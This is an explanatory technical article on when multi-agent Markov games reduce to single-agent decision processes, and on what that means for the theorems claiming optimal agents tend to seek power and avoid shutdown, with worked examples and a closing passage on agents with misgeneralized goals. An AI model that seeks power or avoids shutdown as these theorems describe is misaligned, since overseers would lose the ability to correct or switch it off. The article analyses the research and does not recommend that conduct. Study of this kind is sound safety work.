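# Treating other agents as part of the environment: when a Markov game reduces to a single-agent decision process, and what that does to the power-seeking theorems

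## Decision processes, games and the fixed-environment assumption

Treating other agents as part of the environment is a modelling step in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from reward by trial and error. The modeller singles out one agent, gives it choices and a goal, and writes everyone else's behaviour into the rules for what happens next. This turns a game with several players into a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with a single decision-maker that is much easier to analyse. Some of the best-known mathematical results on whether capable AI systems would seek power are theorems about MDPs. They apply to a world of people, firms and other AI systems only if it is sound to treat those other agents as part of the environment.

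### One agent in a fixed world

An MDP has five components. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office, and this example can illustrate all five.

The *states* are the situations the agent can be in. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. The *actions* are the things the agent can do. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when its battery is low, go back to base and recharge. The *transition kernel*, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. For example, it gives the probability that a search the robot begins on a high battery ends on a low one. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step. The robot gets one point per can, and minus three if its battery dies and someone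 has to rescue it.

The last component is the *discount rate* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a can in the next step counts nine tenths as much as a can now. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that play continues after the current move. Under that interpretation, the robot has a one-in-ten chance at every step that play ends.

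"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the robot's battery wore out with age, a state that recorded only "high" or "low" would not be enough, and the modeller would have to add the battery's age. The modeller can also add what another person remembers, if that is what the state is missing.

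A *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action. It is *stationary* if it depends only on the current state and never changes, and *deterministic* if it always picks the same action in the same state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is both. An environment is also called stationary if its transition kernel and rewards stay the same over time. An ordinary MDP is stationary by definition, because the same table applies at every time step.

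The *value* of a policy from a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect by starting there and following the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The textbook leaves the robot's numbers as symbols, so suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. Suppose also that a search has an even chance of running the battery down a level, from high to low or from low to flat. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy "search when high, recharge when low" satisfies

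$$V(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\left[\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{high}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{low})\right], \qquad V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{high}),$$

which gives about 13.8 from a high battery and 12.4 from a low one. A robot that only ever waits collects one can a step, worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ in total.

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats from any state. With these numbers, "search when high, recharge when low" is optimal, since a different action in either state would lower the value. As Littman notes, every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so a lone agent in a fixed environment never needs to randomize or change its policy over time.

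### The people in the table

The robot's model depends on people but doesn't give them actions or goals of their own. Someone brings the cans while the robot waits, and someone carries the robot home when its battery dies. The table represents what these people do as an average number of cans per step and a penalty of three points.

This follows from how reinforcement learning separates an agent from its environment. The general rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, even if the agent can partly influence it or knows exactly how it works. Everyone on the floor would therefore be part of the robot's environment even if the robot knew their habits perfectly. The rule places all other agents in the environment, but it does not settle whether they will go on behaving as they did when the modeller filled in the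 table.

The staff's behaviour can determine what the robot should do. Suppose they bring a waiting robot 1.4 cans a step instead of one. On a low battery, waiting is now worth 14 and recharging about 13.6, so the optimal policy stops sending the robot back to base, even though only the staff's habits have changed. Now suppose the staff notice that the robot sits by the coffee machine, lose patience and stop bringing cans. The rate of 1.4 held only while the robot behaved in the old way, so a policy computed from it goes wrong once the robot follows that policy.

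### Several players

In a *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game, the other agents choose their own actions. Like an MDP, it has states, a discount rate and a transition kernel. The kernel now depends on a tuple of simultaneous actions, one from each player, and is written $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each player also has their own reward, $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the two definitions symbol by symbol and finds no other difference. A Markov game with $n = 1$ is an MDP. In the office, a caretaker who decides each evening whether to clear the cans away would be a second player, whose action affects what the robot finds and who is rewarded for a tidy floor.

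Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), for two players with directly opposed interests, and proved that both have optimal stationary strategies (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Littman brought the model to machine learning in a 1994 paper, where he objected that in the "solipsistic view" of the MDP other agents can only be part of the environment and are therefore fixed in their behaviour. He thought at the time that he was generalising the MDP. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he explained that Shapley's model came first, that MDPs followed in 1957, and that an MDP is a Markov game in which the other player has only one choice in every state.

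When the other agents make real choices, a player's value and optimal policy depend on those agents' policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state game in which one pair of stationary policies earns the first player 6.71, but the most that player can guarantee against an opponent who plays well is 4.74. The higher figure reflects the opponent's weakness as much as the player's skill. An optimal policy in the MDP sense, one that is best whatever the other players do, need not exist. In rock, paper, scissors, every deterministic policy loses to some opponent, and the policy with the best worst case plays each move with probability 1/3.

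A player that does very well against a fixed opponent can still lose every game to one that learns to exploit it, as Littman showed with a simulated two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one player by Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the value of each action in each state and here took no account of the opponent's moves. Its training opponent moved at random, which is a fixed policy, so the learner faced an MDP. It won 99.4 per cent of its games against a random mover. Littman then fixed the trained player's policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The original player won none of the roughly 5,500 games that followed. Its policy was deterministic, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The challenger learned that defence, which a random mover would not find.

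### The question for power-seeking

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a wide range of options open, which in many environments includes avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the argument to many kinds of decision-maker besides optimal ones. The original theorems, though, concern a single agent and a fixed transition kernel.

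The 2019 paper does include other agents, but only as part of the environment. One of its examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues keep the game's dynamics fixed and vary only the player's reward function, so the ghosts behave the same way whatever the player is rewarded for. They conclude that most reward functions favour staying alive over walking into a nearby ghost. Fixed behaviour is a fair description of an arcade program, but a much less natural one of engineers who suspect that their system has a goal they did not intend.

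Yet people like those engineers are the reason for the research. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about one agent, then conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They add that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. This gap matters because the worry that capable AI would seek power is chiefly about power over people, who can resist, bargain or switch the AI off first. If the theorems fail once others react, the argument that AI would seek power loses a rigorous support in the case it was meant to cover, but critics can't dismiss it for leaving other people out of the mathematics if the theorems still hold.

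The question is when a world with other agents in it can be written as an MDP, and whether the power-seeking theorems still hold for that MDP. One way to get an MDP is to fix the other players' policies, so that their choices become part of the randomness in the transition kernel. The other is to enlarge the state to include whatever the other players remember or have learned, which is the same repair used for the worn battery. Garrido-Merchán treats the reduction as exact when the others' policies are stationary, and also when they have a finite memory that the state includes. He sharply criticizes a looser claim, common in practice, that any agent learning among other agents faces an MDP. He classes this as a resemblance of form that holds only while the others' policies stay fixed, and so fails when all the agents are learning at once.

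The theorems hold for some MDPs and not for others, so reducing a game to an MDP doesn't guarantee that they apply. Other people are unpredictable, so treating them as part of the environment usually adds randomness to an environment that may have had none. Turner and colleagues allow for chance, but they warn that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy. That condition requires, roughly, that whatever the agent can do after one choice has a copy among the things it can do after another. For example, a guard who watches only one of two otherwise identical doors may break this symmetry.

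The theorems also need one fixed kernel, but other players change it as they learn. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe this as a moving target, because each learner's environment shifts as the other learners adapt. Their example is a predator that has to decide whether its prey will keep to one strategy, change slowly or change abruptly, and whether the prey is also modelling the predator.

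The last premise, that the transition kernel stays the same when the goal changes, is easy to overlook because it holds automatically in a one-agent model. It is needed because saying that *most* reward functions favour an action means comparing what is optimal under many goals in the same environment. Walls and batteries satisfy the premise, but a person who treats a machine differently depending on the goal it appears to have does not, even if the person's response to each goal is fixed and predictable.

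## Fixing the other players' policies

Fixing the other players' policies in a Markov game replaces every choice they make with its average effect. For example, the robot's model in the office used an average yield of two cans per search, and an average like that could account for another player's choices. Suppose a search brings in four cans when the caretaker has left them out and none when he has cleared them away. If he clears them half the time, whatever the robot does, a search yields two cans on average, and the robot can plan with that average.

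### Averaging over the others' actions

Single out one player, $i$, and suppose that every other player $j$ follows a stationary policy $\pi_j$. In state $s$, player $i$ picks an action $a_i$ while the others pick some combination of actions, written $a_{-i}$. If they randomise independently of each other, the probability of that combination, written $p(a_{-i} \mid s)$, is the product of the individual probabilities $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$. Each combination leads to its own next-state probabilities and its own reward for player $i$. Weighting these by how likely the combination is gives

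$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar{R}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid s)\; R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

These are the formulas of Proposition 7.11 in Garrido-Merchán. Together with the game's states, its discount rate and player $i$'s own actions, they make up the *induced MDP*.

It really is an MDP. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, note that the averaged probabilities still add up to 1, as an average of probability distributions must. The others' action probabilities depend only on the current state and never change, so the averaged table has the same two properties. (If the others also remember things, the state has to include what they remember.)

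Player $i$'s expected total reward is also the same in the game and in the induced MDP, whatever policy it follows. This is because in both models, after any history that ends in state $s$, choosing $a_i$ leads to $s'$ with probability $T_i(s' \mid s, a_i)$ and gives an expected reward of $\bar{R}_i(s, a_i)$. Yorulmaz, Aydin and Basar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, state this equality for policies that depend only on the current state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) has a proof for games of finite length that covers policies which randomise or use the whole history of play. Perfect memory gives the player no advantage here, because the others' next moves don't depend on the past.

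A *best response* is a policy that earns a player at least as much as any other policy would, given the other players' policies. Since every policy has the same value in both models, the best responses in the game are exactly the optimal policies of the induced MDP. Known results about optimal policies therefore apply to best responses too. For example, there is always a best response that is stationary and deterministic. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2020) treats this as well known.

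A deterministic policy can be a best response even in rock, paper, scissors, where every deterministic policy loses to some opponent, because a best response only has to do well against one opponent. If that opponent plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, "always paper" wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent, and no policy does better.

Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, proves that checking whether a policy is a best response only requires considering one action at a time. In each state, the check compares the returns the player would get by taking each action once and then going back to the policy. The policy is a best response exactly when, in every state, it uses only actions with the highest return.

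The averaging makes two assumptions about how the others randomise. The first is that they do so independently, which is why their individual probabilities can be multiplied. This assumption is easy to relax. If the caretaker and the cleaner coordinate by tossing one coin each evening, their joint probabilities replace the product and nothing else changes. The second assumption is that they randomise afresh at every step. Suppose instead that the caretaker tosses a coin once, on his first day, and is then always tidy or always untidy. The chance that he clears the cans on the first evening is still one half, but a robot that finds them gone can infer that he will clear them every evening, so a table with one half in every row is wrong from the second evening on.

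*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) classes this case as a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. Here the hidden part is which policy the opponent drew. Zhu and Lin show that a best response to such an opponent may need more than any fixed length of memory and is hard to compute.

### Identity, exact reduction and analogy

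The claim that a game "is" an MDP has several senses, which Garrido-Merchán sorts into three grades. His test is whether translating between the two models preserves the value of every combination of policies, and with it the set of solutions.

- A *definitional identity* holds when the models are the same object under two names. A Markov game with one player is an MDP in this sense, and there is nothing to prove.
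- An *exact reduction* connects two models that differ on paper, and a theorem shows that values and solutions carry over from one to the other.
- A *structural analogy* is a likeness of form. The translation loses some solutions, or works only under an assumption that often fails.

By this test, treating the other agents as part of the environment is an exact reduction when their policies are fixed, because the induced MDP preserves both values and best responses, but it is only an analogy when they are learning. $T_i$ depends on the others' policies, so it changes as they learn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors. Paper is the best response to a player who always plays rock, but it stops being the best response as that player updates, even though the observed state has not changed.

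Researchers can make the reduction exact by fixing the other players' policies. Yan and colleagues let one agent learn at a time and freeze all the others until it has finished. The learner then faces a true MDP in each phase, and any single-agent method can be used. This is possible in a simulator, where the experimenter controls every agent's policy. Nobody can freeze the policies of a company's competitors or of the engineers who oversee an AI system, so outside the laboratory a fixed policy is an assumption about how people behave, which may hold for a week but not for a year.

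### The fork example

A six-state game illustrates the reduction. The agent begins at the *start*, where it can go left to room A or right to a *hub*. At the hub, it chooses the exit to room B or the exit to room C. The sixth state is a jail, Z. Once the agent enters a room or the jail, it stays there for good.

A guard stands at the hub and is the second player. He acts at the same moment as the agent picks an exit, and he has four options. He can stand aside, send the agent to jail, close exit B or close exit C. An agent that picks a closed exit comes out of the other one. The two choices together settle where the agent ends up:

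| | Guard stands aside | Guard jails | Guard closes B | Guard closes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks B** | B | Z | C | B |
| **Agent picks C** | C | Z | C | B |

There is no chance in this game so far. Once the guard has a policy, averaging over it turns the four columns into one set of probabilities for each exit. Everything away from the hub stays the same whatever the guard does: left leads to A with probability 1, right leads to the hub with probability 1, and A, B, C and Z each lead back to themselves. The induced kernels therefore differ only at the hub:

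| Guard's policy | Agent picks B | Agent picks C |
|---|---|---|
| Always stands aside | B with probability 1 | C with probability 1 |
| Always jails | Z with probability 1 | Z with probability 1 |
| Jails with probability $q$, otherwise stands aside | B with probability $1-q$, Z with probability $q$ | C with probability $1-q$, Z with probability $q$ |

Each row is a different MDP. If the guard stands aside, the agent can choose between two rooms at the hub. If the guard always jails the agent, its two actions there have the same effect. If he jails it with probability $q$, the MDP has random transitions, and his decision is the only source of that randomness.

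The agent's best response depends on the guard's policy. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends in room A, 1 for each step in room B, and nothing elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Room A is one step away, so going left is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$. Room B is two steps away and the agent reaches it with probability $1-q$, so going right and picking B is worth $0.9^2 \times (1-q) \times 10 = 8.1(1-q)$.

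Going right is better as long as $q$ is below 4/9. Above that, the agent should settle for room A. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, so an observer who saw it go left could mistake its belief about the guard for a lack of interest in room B.

### Why extra options never hurt against fixed policies

In an induced MDP, we can prove that an agent who gains an option can always ignore it, and the proof shows what this depends on.

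If the agent in an induced MDP gains an extra action, $x$, in one state, $k$, and the others' policies stay fixed, the transition probabilities and rewards for its old actions don't change. The agent can still follow any of its old policies by never using $x$, and each yields the same reward as before. So, from every state, the agent's best policy when $x$ is available is at least as good as its best policy without it. The same argument covers any number of extra actions.

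It is also possible to say when the new action helps. Write $V^*(s)$ for the agent's optimal value from state $s$ before the change. These values satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, in which the value of a state is the value of the best action there:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[\bar{R}_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_i(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')\right].$$

We can evaluate the expression in brackets for the new action $x$ in state $k$, using the old values. If the result is more than $V^*(k)$, the agent gains, because it can take $x$ once and then return to its old optimal policy. Otherwise, the old values still satisfy the equation with $x$ included. The equation has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so the optimal values have not changed.

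In the fork, an agent that can only go left has an optimal value of 4.5. If the way to the right is opened, its optimal value becomes the larger of 4.5 and $8.1(1-q)$. This is 8.1 if the guard always stands aside ($q=0$), and still 4.5 if the guard always jails the agent ($q=1$), because the agent can still go left. As long as the guard's policy is fixed, opening the right-hand path cannot make the agent worse off.

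The proof assumes that the old actions keep their old consequences, which fails if the other players react to the new option. Garrido-Merchán gives an example where adding a free link to a network raises the cost of the equilibrium by a factor of 4/3, because everyone changes route. If only one traveller gained the link and everyone else kept to their old routes, that traveller would be no worse off, as the proof guarantees.

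### What the induced MDP leaves open

Solving the induced MDP gives a player's best response to the others' fixed policies, but it doesn't show whether the others have reason to keep those policies. Suppose the guard is rewarded only for jailing the agent. If the agent assumes the guard will stand aside, its best response is to go right, which is worth 8.1. But the guard's best response is then to jail the agent, leaving it with nothing.

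When each player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*. In the guard example, the agent going left and the guard always jailing is one. Left is the agent's best choice against a guard who always jails, and the guard can't improve on his policy because the agent never reaches him. Garrido-Merchán describes an equilibrium as several induced MDPs solved at once, each built from the solutions of the others. Solving one MDP while the other players' policies are held fixed does not usually produce an equilibrium. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* that when one player revises its strategy, it changes what is best for the others, which prompts them to revise theirs.

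The reduction also doesn't predict what the other players will do. The formula uses their action probabilities but not their rewards, so swapping one guard for another with opposite aims but the same policy leaves the MDP unchanged. The modeller has to get the probabilities from somewhere else, and a poor guess can lead to bad outcomes even when all the players want the same thing.

Garrido-Merchán shows this with a game in which two partners always receive the same payoff. Each picks one of three actions. They get 10 if both pick the first, 6 if both pick the second and 4 if both pick the third. If one picks the first and the other the second, they lose 20, and every other mismatch gives them 0. Against a partner who picks at random, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the third is the best response. Two learners who both start from these estimates settle on the third action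 and get 4 instead of the available 10, because the estimates assume a random partner and neither partner picks at random.

The last thing missing is a guarantee against a player who re-optimises. Garrido-Merchán's two-state game, with its payoffs of 6.71 and 4.74, shows how much this can matter. The players have opposite interests, and play alternates between the two states whatever they do. In state 0 the first player wins 1 if both pick the same action and loses 1 otherwise. In state 1 the first player's payoffs are

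| | Opponent's first action | Opponent's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 0 | 3 |
| **Second action** | 2 | −1 |

The opponent plays the first action a quarter of the time in both states, and the first player plays its first action 80 per cent of the time. Averaging over both policies gives the first player an expected reward of −0.3 per visit to state 0 and 1.75 per visit to state 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected discounted return from state 0 is 6.711.

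The first player could do much better against this opponent. In the induced MDP its best choice is the second action in state 0, worth 0.5, and the first action in state 1, worth 2.25. That policy earns 13.29, but it is predictable, and an opponent who re-optimises against it can hold the first player to −1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1. The safest policy plays each action half the time in both states. It earns 4.737, the *value of the game*, which is the most the first player can guarantee.

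| First player's policy | Earns against the fixed opponent | Earns against an opponent who re-optimises |
|---|---|---|
| First action 80 per cent of the time | 6.71 | −1.26 |
| Best response to the fixed opponent | 13.29 | −5.26 |
| Each action half the time | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The best response earns the most against the opponent it was computed for and the least against one who adapts to it. The power-seeking theorems are about optimal policies, so in a game reduced this way, they describe best responses.

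## What the power-seeking theorems assume

A best response is an optimal policy for one agent with one reward function. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and look for actions that are optimal under most reward functions. They start with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition kernel, which together form an MDP without its rewards.

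The fork example is an environment of this kind if the guard always stands aside. The agent then can't reach the jail, Z, but Z still counts as one of the six states.

### Visit distributions

The theorems compare what an agent can do after one action with what it can do after another, so they need a way to list what it can do. A *visit distribution* records how much discounted time a policy $\pi$ spends in each state, starting from $s$:

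$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a column of zeros with a single 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$. In the fork the agent can do three things from the start, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ their visit distributions are

| | Start | Hub | A | B | C | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
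| **Right, then B** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right, then C** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. A policy's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward of that state. With rewards of 0.5 in room A and 1 in room B, the top two rows give 4.5 and 8.1, as before.

The rows depend on the environment and the discount rate but not on any reward. The full set of rows, written $\mathcal{F}(s)$, therefore lists the agent's options whatever its goal.

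### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they draw a reward function $R$ from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let the agent play optimally for it, and average over the draws:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so the result stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

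Suppose the reward of each state in the fork is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In room A the agent can only get that room's reward, which is 1/2 on average. At the hub it can choose the better of two rooms, whose reward is 2/3 on average, so the hub has more POWER than room A. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average, so going right is the POWER-seeking action in the fork. At the start, an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 can choose among three rooms, so its POWER is close to 3/4.

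The definition assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give odd results. As Turner and colleagues point out, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They also define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, which has five final states and uniformly distributed rewards, an agent has a POWER of 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five states, 3/4 if it knows how to reach only three, and 1/2 if it acts at random.

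POWER also depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else, room A has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. A general claim that the hub gives the agent more power has to account for such cases.

### Orbits and "most"

Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling which states get which rewards. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions this can produce. With six different rewards on the six states of the fork, an orbit has 720 members. A statement such as "right is optimal rather than left" holds for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make right strictly better than left as make left strictly better than right. Ties count for neither side. The same definition works for a distribution over reward functions, whose orbit contains its shuffled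 versions.

A reward function that gives 1 in four states, 0.9 in one and −100 in one has an orbit of 30 members, because the 0.9 can go in any of six states and the −100 in any of the remaining five. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, only the room it ends up in matters. It should then go right if B or C gives more reward than A.

| Reward in room A | Arrangements | Right is better | Left is better | Tie |
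|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Right wins in the 10 arrangements where room A has the −100 or the 0.9, because at least one of B and C then has a 1. Left wins in the 2 arrangements where A has a 1 and B and C have the −100 and the 0.9. In the other 18, A has a 1 and so does at least one of B and C, so left and right tie.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one. Only a third of the orbit strictly favours right, and even an equal split would have been enough. Counting also weights every arrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice. If rewards are independent and uniform, each of the three rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so right is optimal in the long run with probability 2/3.

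### The swap argument

In every orbit, right is strictly better in the long run for at least as many reward functions as left is. To prove this, take a reward function for which left is strictly better, which means that room A has a higher reward than B and C. Now swap the rewards of A and B. Room B now has the highest reward, so right is strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each member of the orbit for which left is strictly better has its own partner for which right is.

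The general version needs a definition. The options after action $a$ *contain a copy* of the options after action $a'$ if there is a relabelling of the states, $\phi$, that turns every visit distribution available after $a'$ into one available after $a$. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs and leave the others alone, so that applying it twice changes nothing. Write $V_a(R)$ for the most the agent can earn under $R$ if it begins with $a$, and $\phi R$ for the reward function after the same relabelling. If $R$ strictly favours $a'$, then

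$$V_a(\phi R) \;\ge\; V_{a'}(R) \;>\; V_a(R) \;\ge\; V_{a'}(\phi R).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent can start with $a$ and carry out a relabelled version of its best plan after $a'$, which earns the same because the rewards are relabelled too. The strict inequality holds by the assumption about $R$. The right-hand inequality holds because, by the reverse relabelling, the agent can earn after $a$ under $R$ anything it can earn after $a'$ under $\phi R$. So $\phi R$ strictly favours $a$.

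Both outer steps assume that the agent has the same two sets of options under $R$ and under $\phi R$. If changing the reward function also changed what the agent could do, neither step would follow.

### What the theorems state

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues is about actions that keep options open. Suppose the options after $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$. If the agent can't return to its present state after $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions over reward functions. If the agent can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those actions now (or an action with identical effects), then $a$ is also optimal rather than $a'$ for most reward functions. Both results hold at every discount rate.

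The fork doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that goes right spends a step in the hub and the left has no matching state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is better if $9R(A) > 0.9R(\text{hub}) + 8.1\max(R(B), R(C))$. Among the 30 arrangements, left is now better in eight former ties, because room A has reward 1 and the hub has less. One arrangement moves from right to left, because the hub has reward −100 and room A has 0.9. The count becomes 9 for right, 11 for left and 10 ties, so right is no longer optimal for "most" reward functions.

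The hub still has more POWER than room A in 10 arrangements and less in only 2, because POWER excludes the state's own reward. An optimal action can therefore lead to less POWER than an alternative. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet with uniformly distributed rewards the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the extra POWER lies on a detour.

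Proposition 6.9 would apply to the fork if the left side had one more state. If the agent had to pass through a lobby to get to room A, swapping the lobby with the hub and A with B would give an exact copy. Without the lobby, right is still the more likely choice under independent uniform rewards, with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma/6$, or 0.65 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but the guarantee no longer holds for every orbit.

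Theorem 6.13 has a condition that is easier to meet, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward per step. What matters for these agents is a policy's *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. From the start of the fork, three such distributions are possible, with all the time spent in A, all in B or all in C. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of recurrent state distributions such that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$. Suppose also that all other recurrent state distributions that could be uniquely optimal give zero weight to the states visited in $D$ and $D'$. Then, for most reward functions, it is optimal to end up in $D$ rather than $D'$. In the fork, $D$ is B and C, $D'$ is A, and swapping A with B gives the copy. Room C has no counterpart in $D'$, so the reverse statement is false, and going left is not optimal for most reward functions.

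Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can also reach at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. The agent may still pass through the first state, but it cannot pass through shutdown if the modeller represents shutdown as a state with no exit. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

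These results concern exact averages. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate, so a strict difference in POWER at $\gamma = 1$ persists for $\gamma$ close to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding link for optimal actions to future work. The fork shows why this link is delicate. When $\gamma$ is just below 1, the vote in the orbit above is ten to ten, because the hub's reward still breaks eight of the ties.

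### The premises

The statements and the swap argument rest on seven premises.

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent observes the full state, so its policy can be a rule from states to actions.
- The transition kernel stays the same over time. One table generates every visit distribution.
- Rewards attach to states. Suppose instead that they attached to whole sequences of actions, and that the agent had two buttons to choose from in every state. There would be as many sequences after left as after right, even though the buttons in room A do nothing, and the majority for right would disappear.
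- The agent's policy is optimal for its reward function.
- The options on one side contain a copy of those on the other.
- The kernel stays the same when the rewards are permuted.

The theorems allow random transitions, although many people believe that they require determinism. The 2019 draft did assume determinism, but the version that Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021 does not. The worked example in that version is deterministic only for clarity.

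Random transitions can still rule out a copy, and Turner and colleagues warn about this "irregular stochasticity" for Theorem 6.13 in particular. They hope future work will deal with sets of options that are almost copies of each other. Other agents appear in the paper's conjecture about resources but in none of the theorems.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the requirement of optimal play in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if some permutation of the parameter turns every case in which it favours $A$ into a case in which it favours $B$. This definition states the property that the swap argument uses, so the same count gives a majority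 for $B$ in every orbit.

They also settle whether several swaps give a larger majority, which the earlier paper left open. If there are $n$ permutations that never produce the same result twice, at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the fork with average reward, the agent's top reward can move from room A to room B or to room C, so $n = 2$. The count of 10 to 2 is well above the required 2 to 1.

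Many kinds of agent pass this test. An agent that seeks the lowest reward passes, because if it goes to room A under one reward function, it will go to room B when the two rooms' rewards are swapped. An agent that picks one of the three rooms at random also passes, because it goes right two times in three whatever the rewards are. An agent that goes left regardless of its parameter is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

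A procedure may also fail to be retargetable because it isn't good enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room under the rewards they consider, so no change to those rewards can make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that explores further might stay in the first room because the key there has a higher reward than a sword outside. Swapping the two rewards would then make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

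This theorem is stated without a transition kernel, but applying it still takes extra work when the world reacts to the agent's goals. The reactions would become part of the procedure, and one would have to show that swapping two rewards still flips the choice with those reactions included. The paper's game examples keep the rules of the game fixed.

### Agents with learned goals

A trained agent may not have the goal its designers rewarded, but its goal isn't a random draw from all possible goals either. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, if the coin in the game CoinRun was always at the end of the level during training, the agent's goal may be to get the coin or to reach the end. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent can run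 past it.

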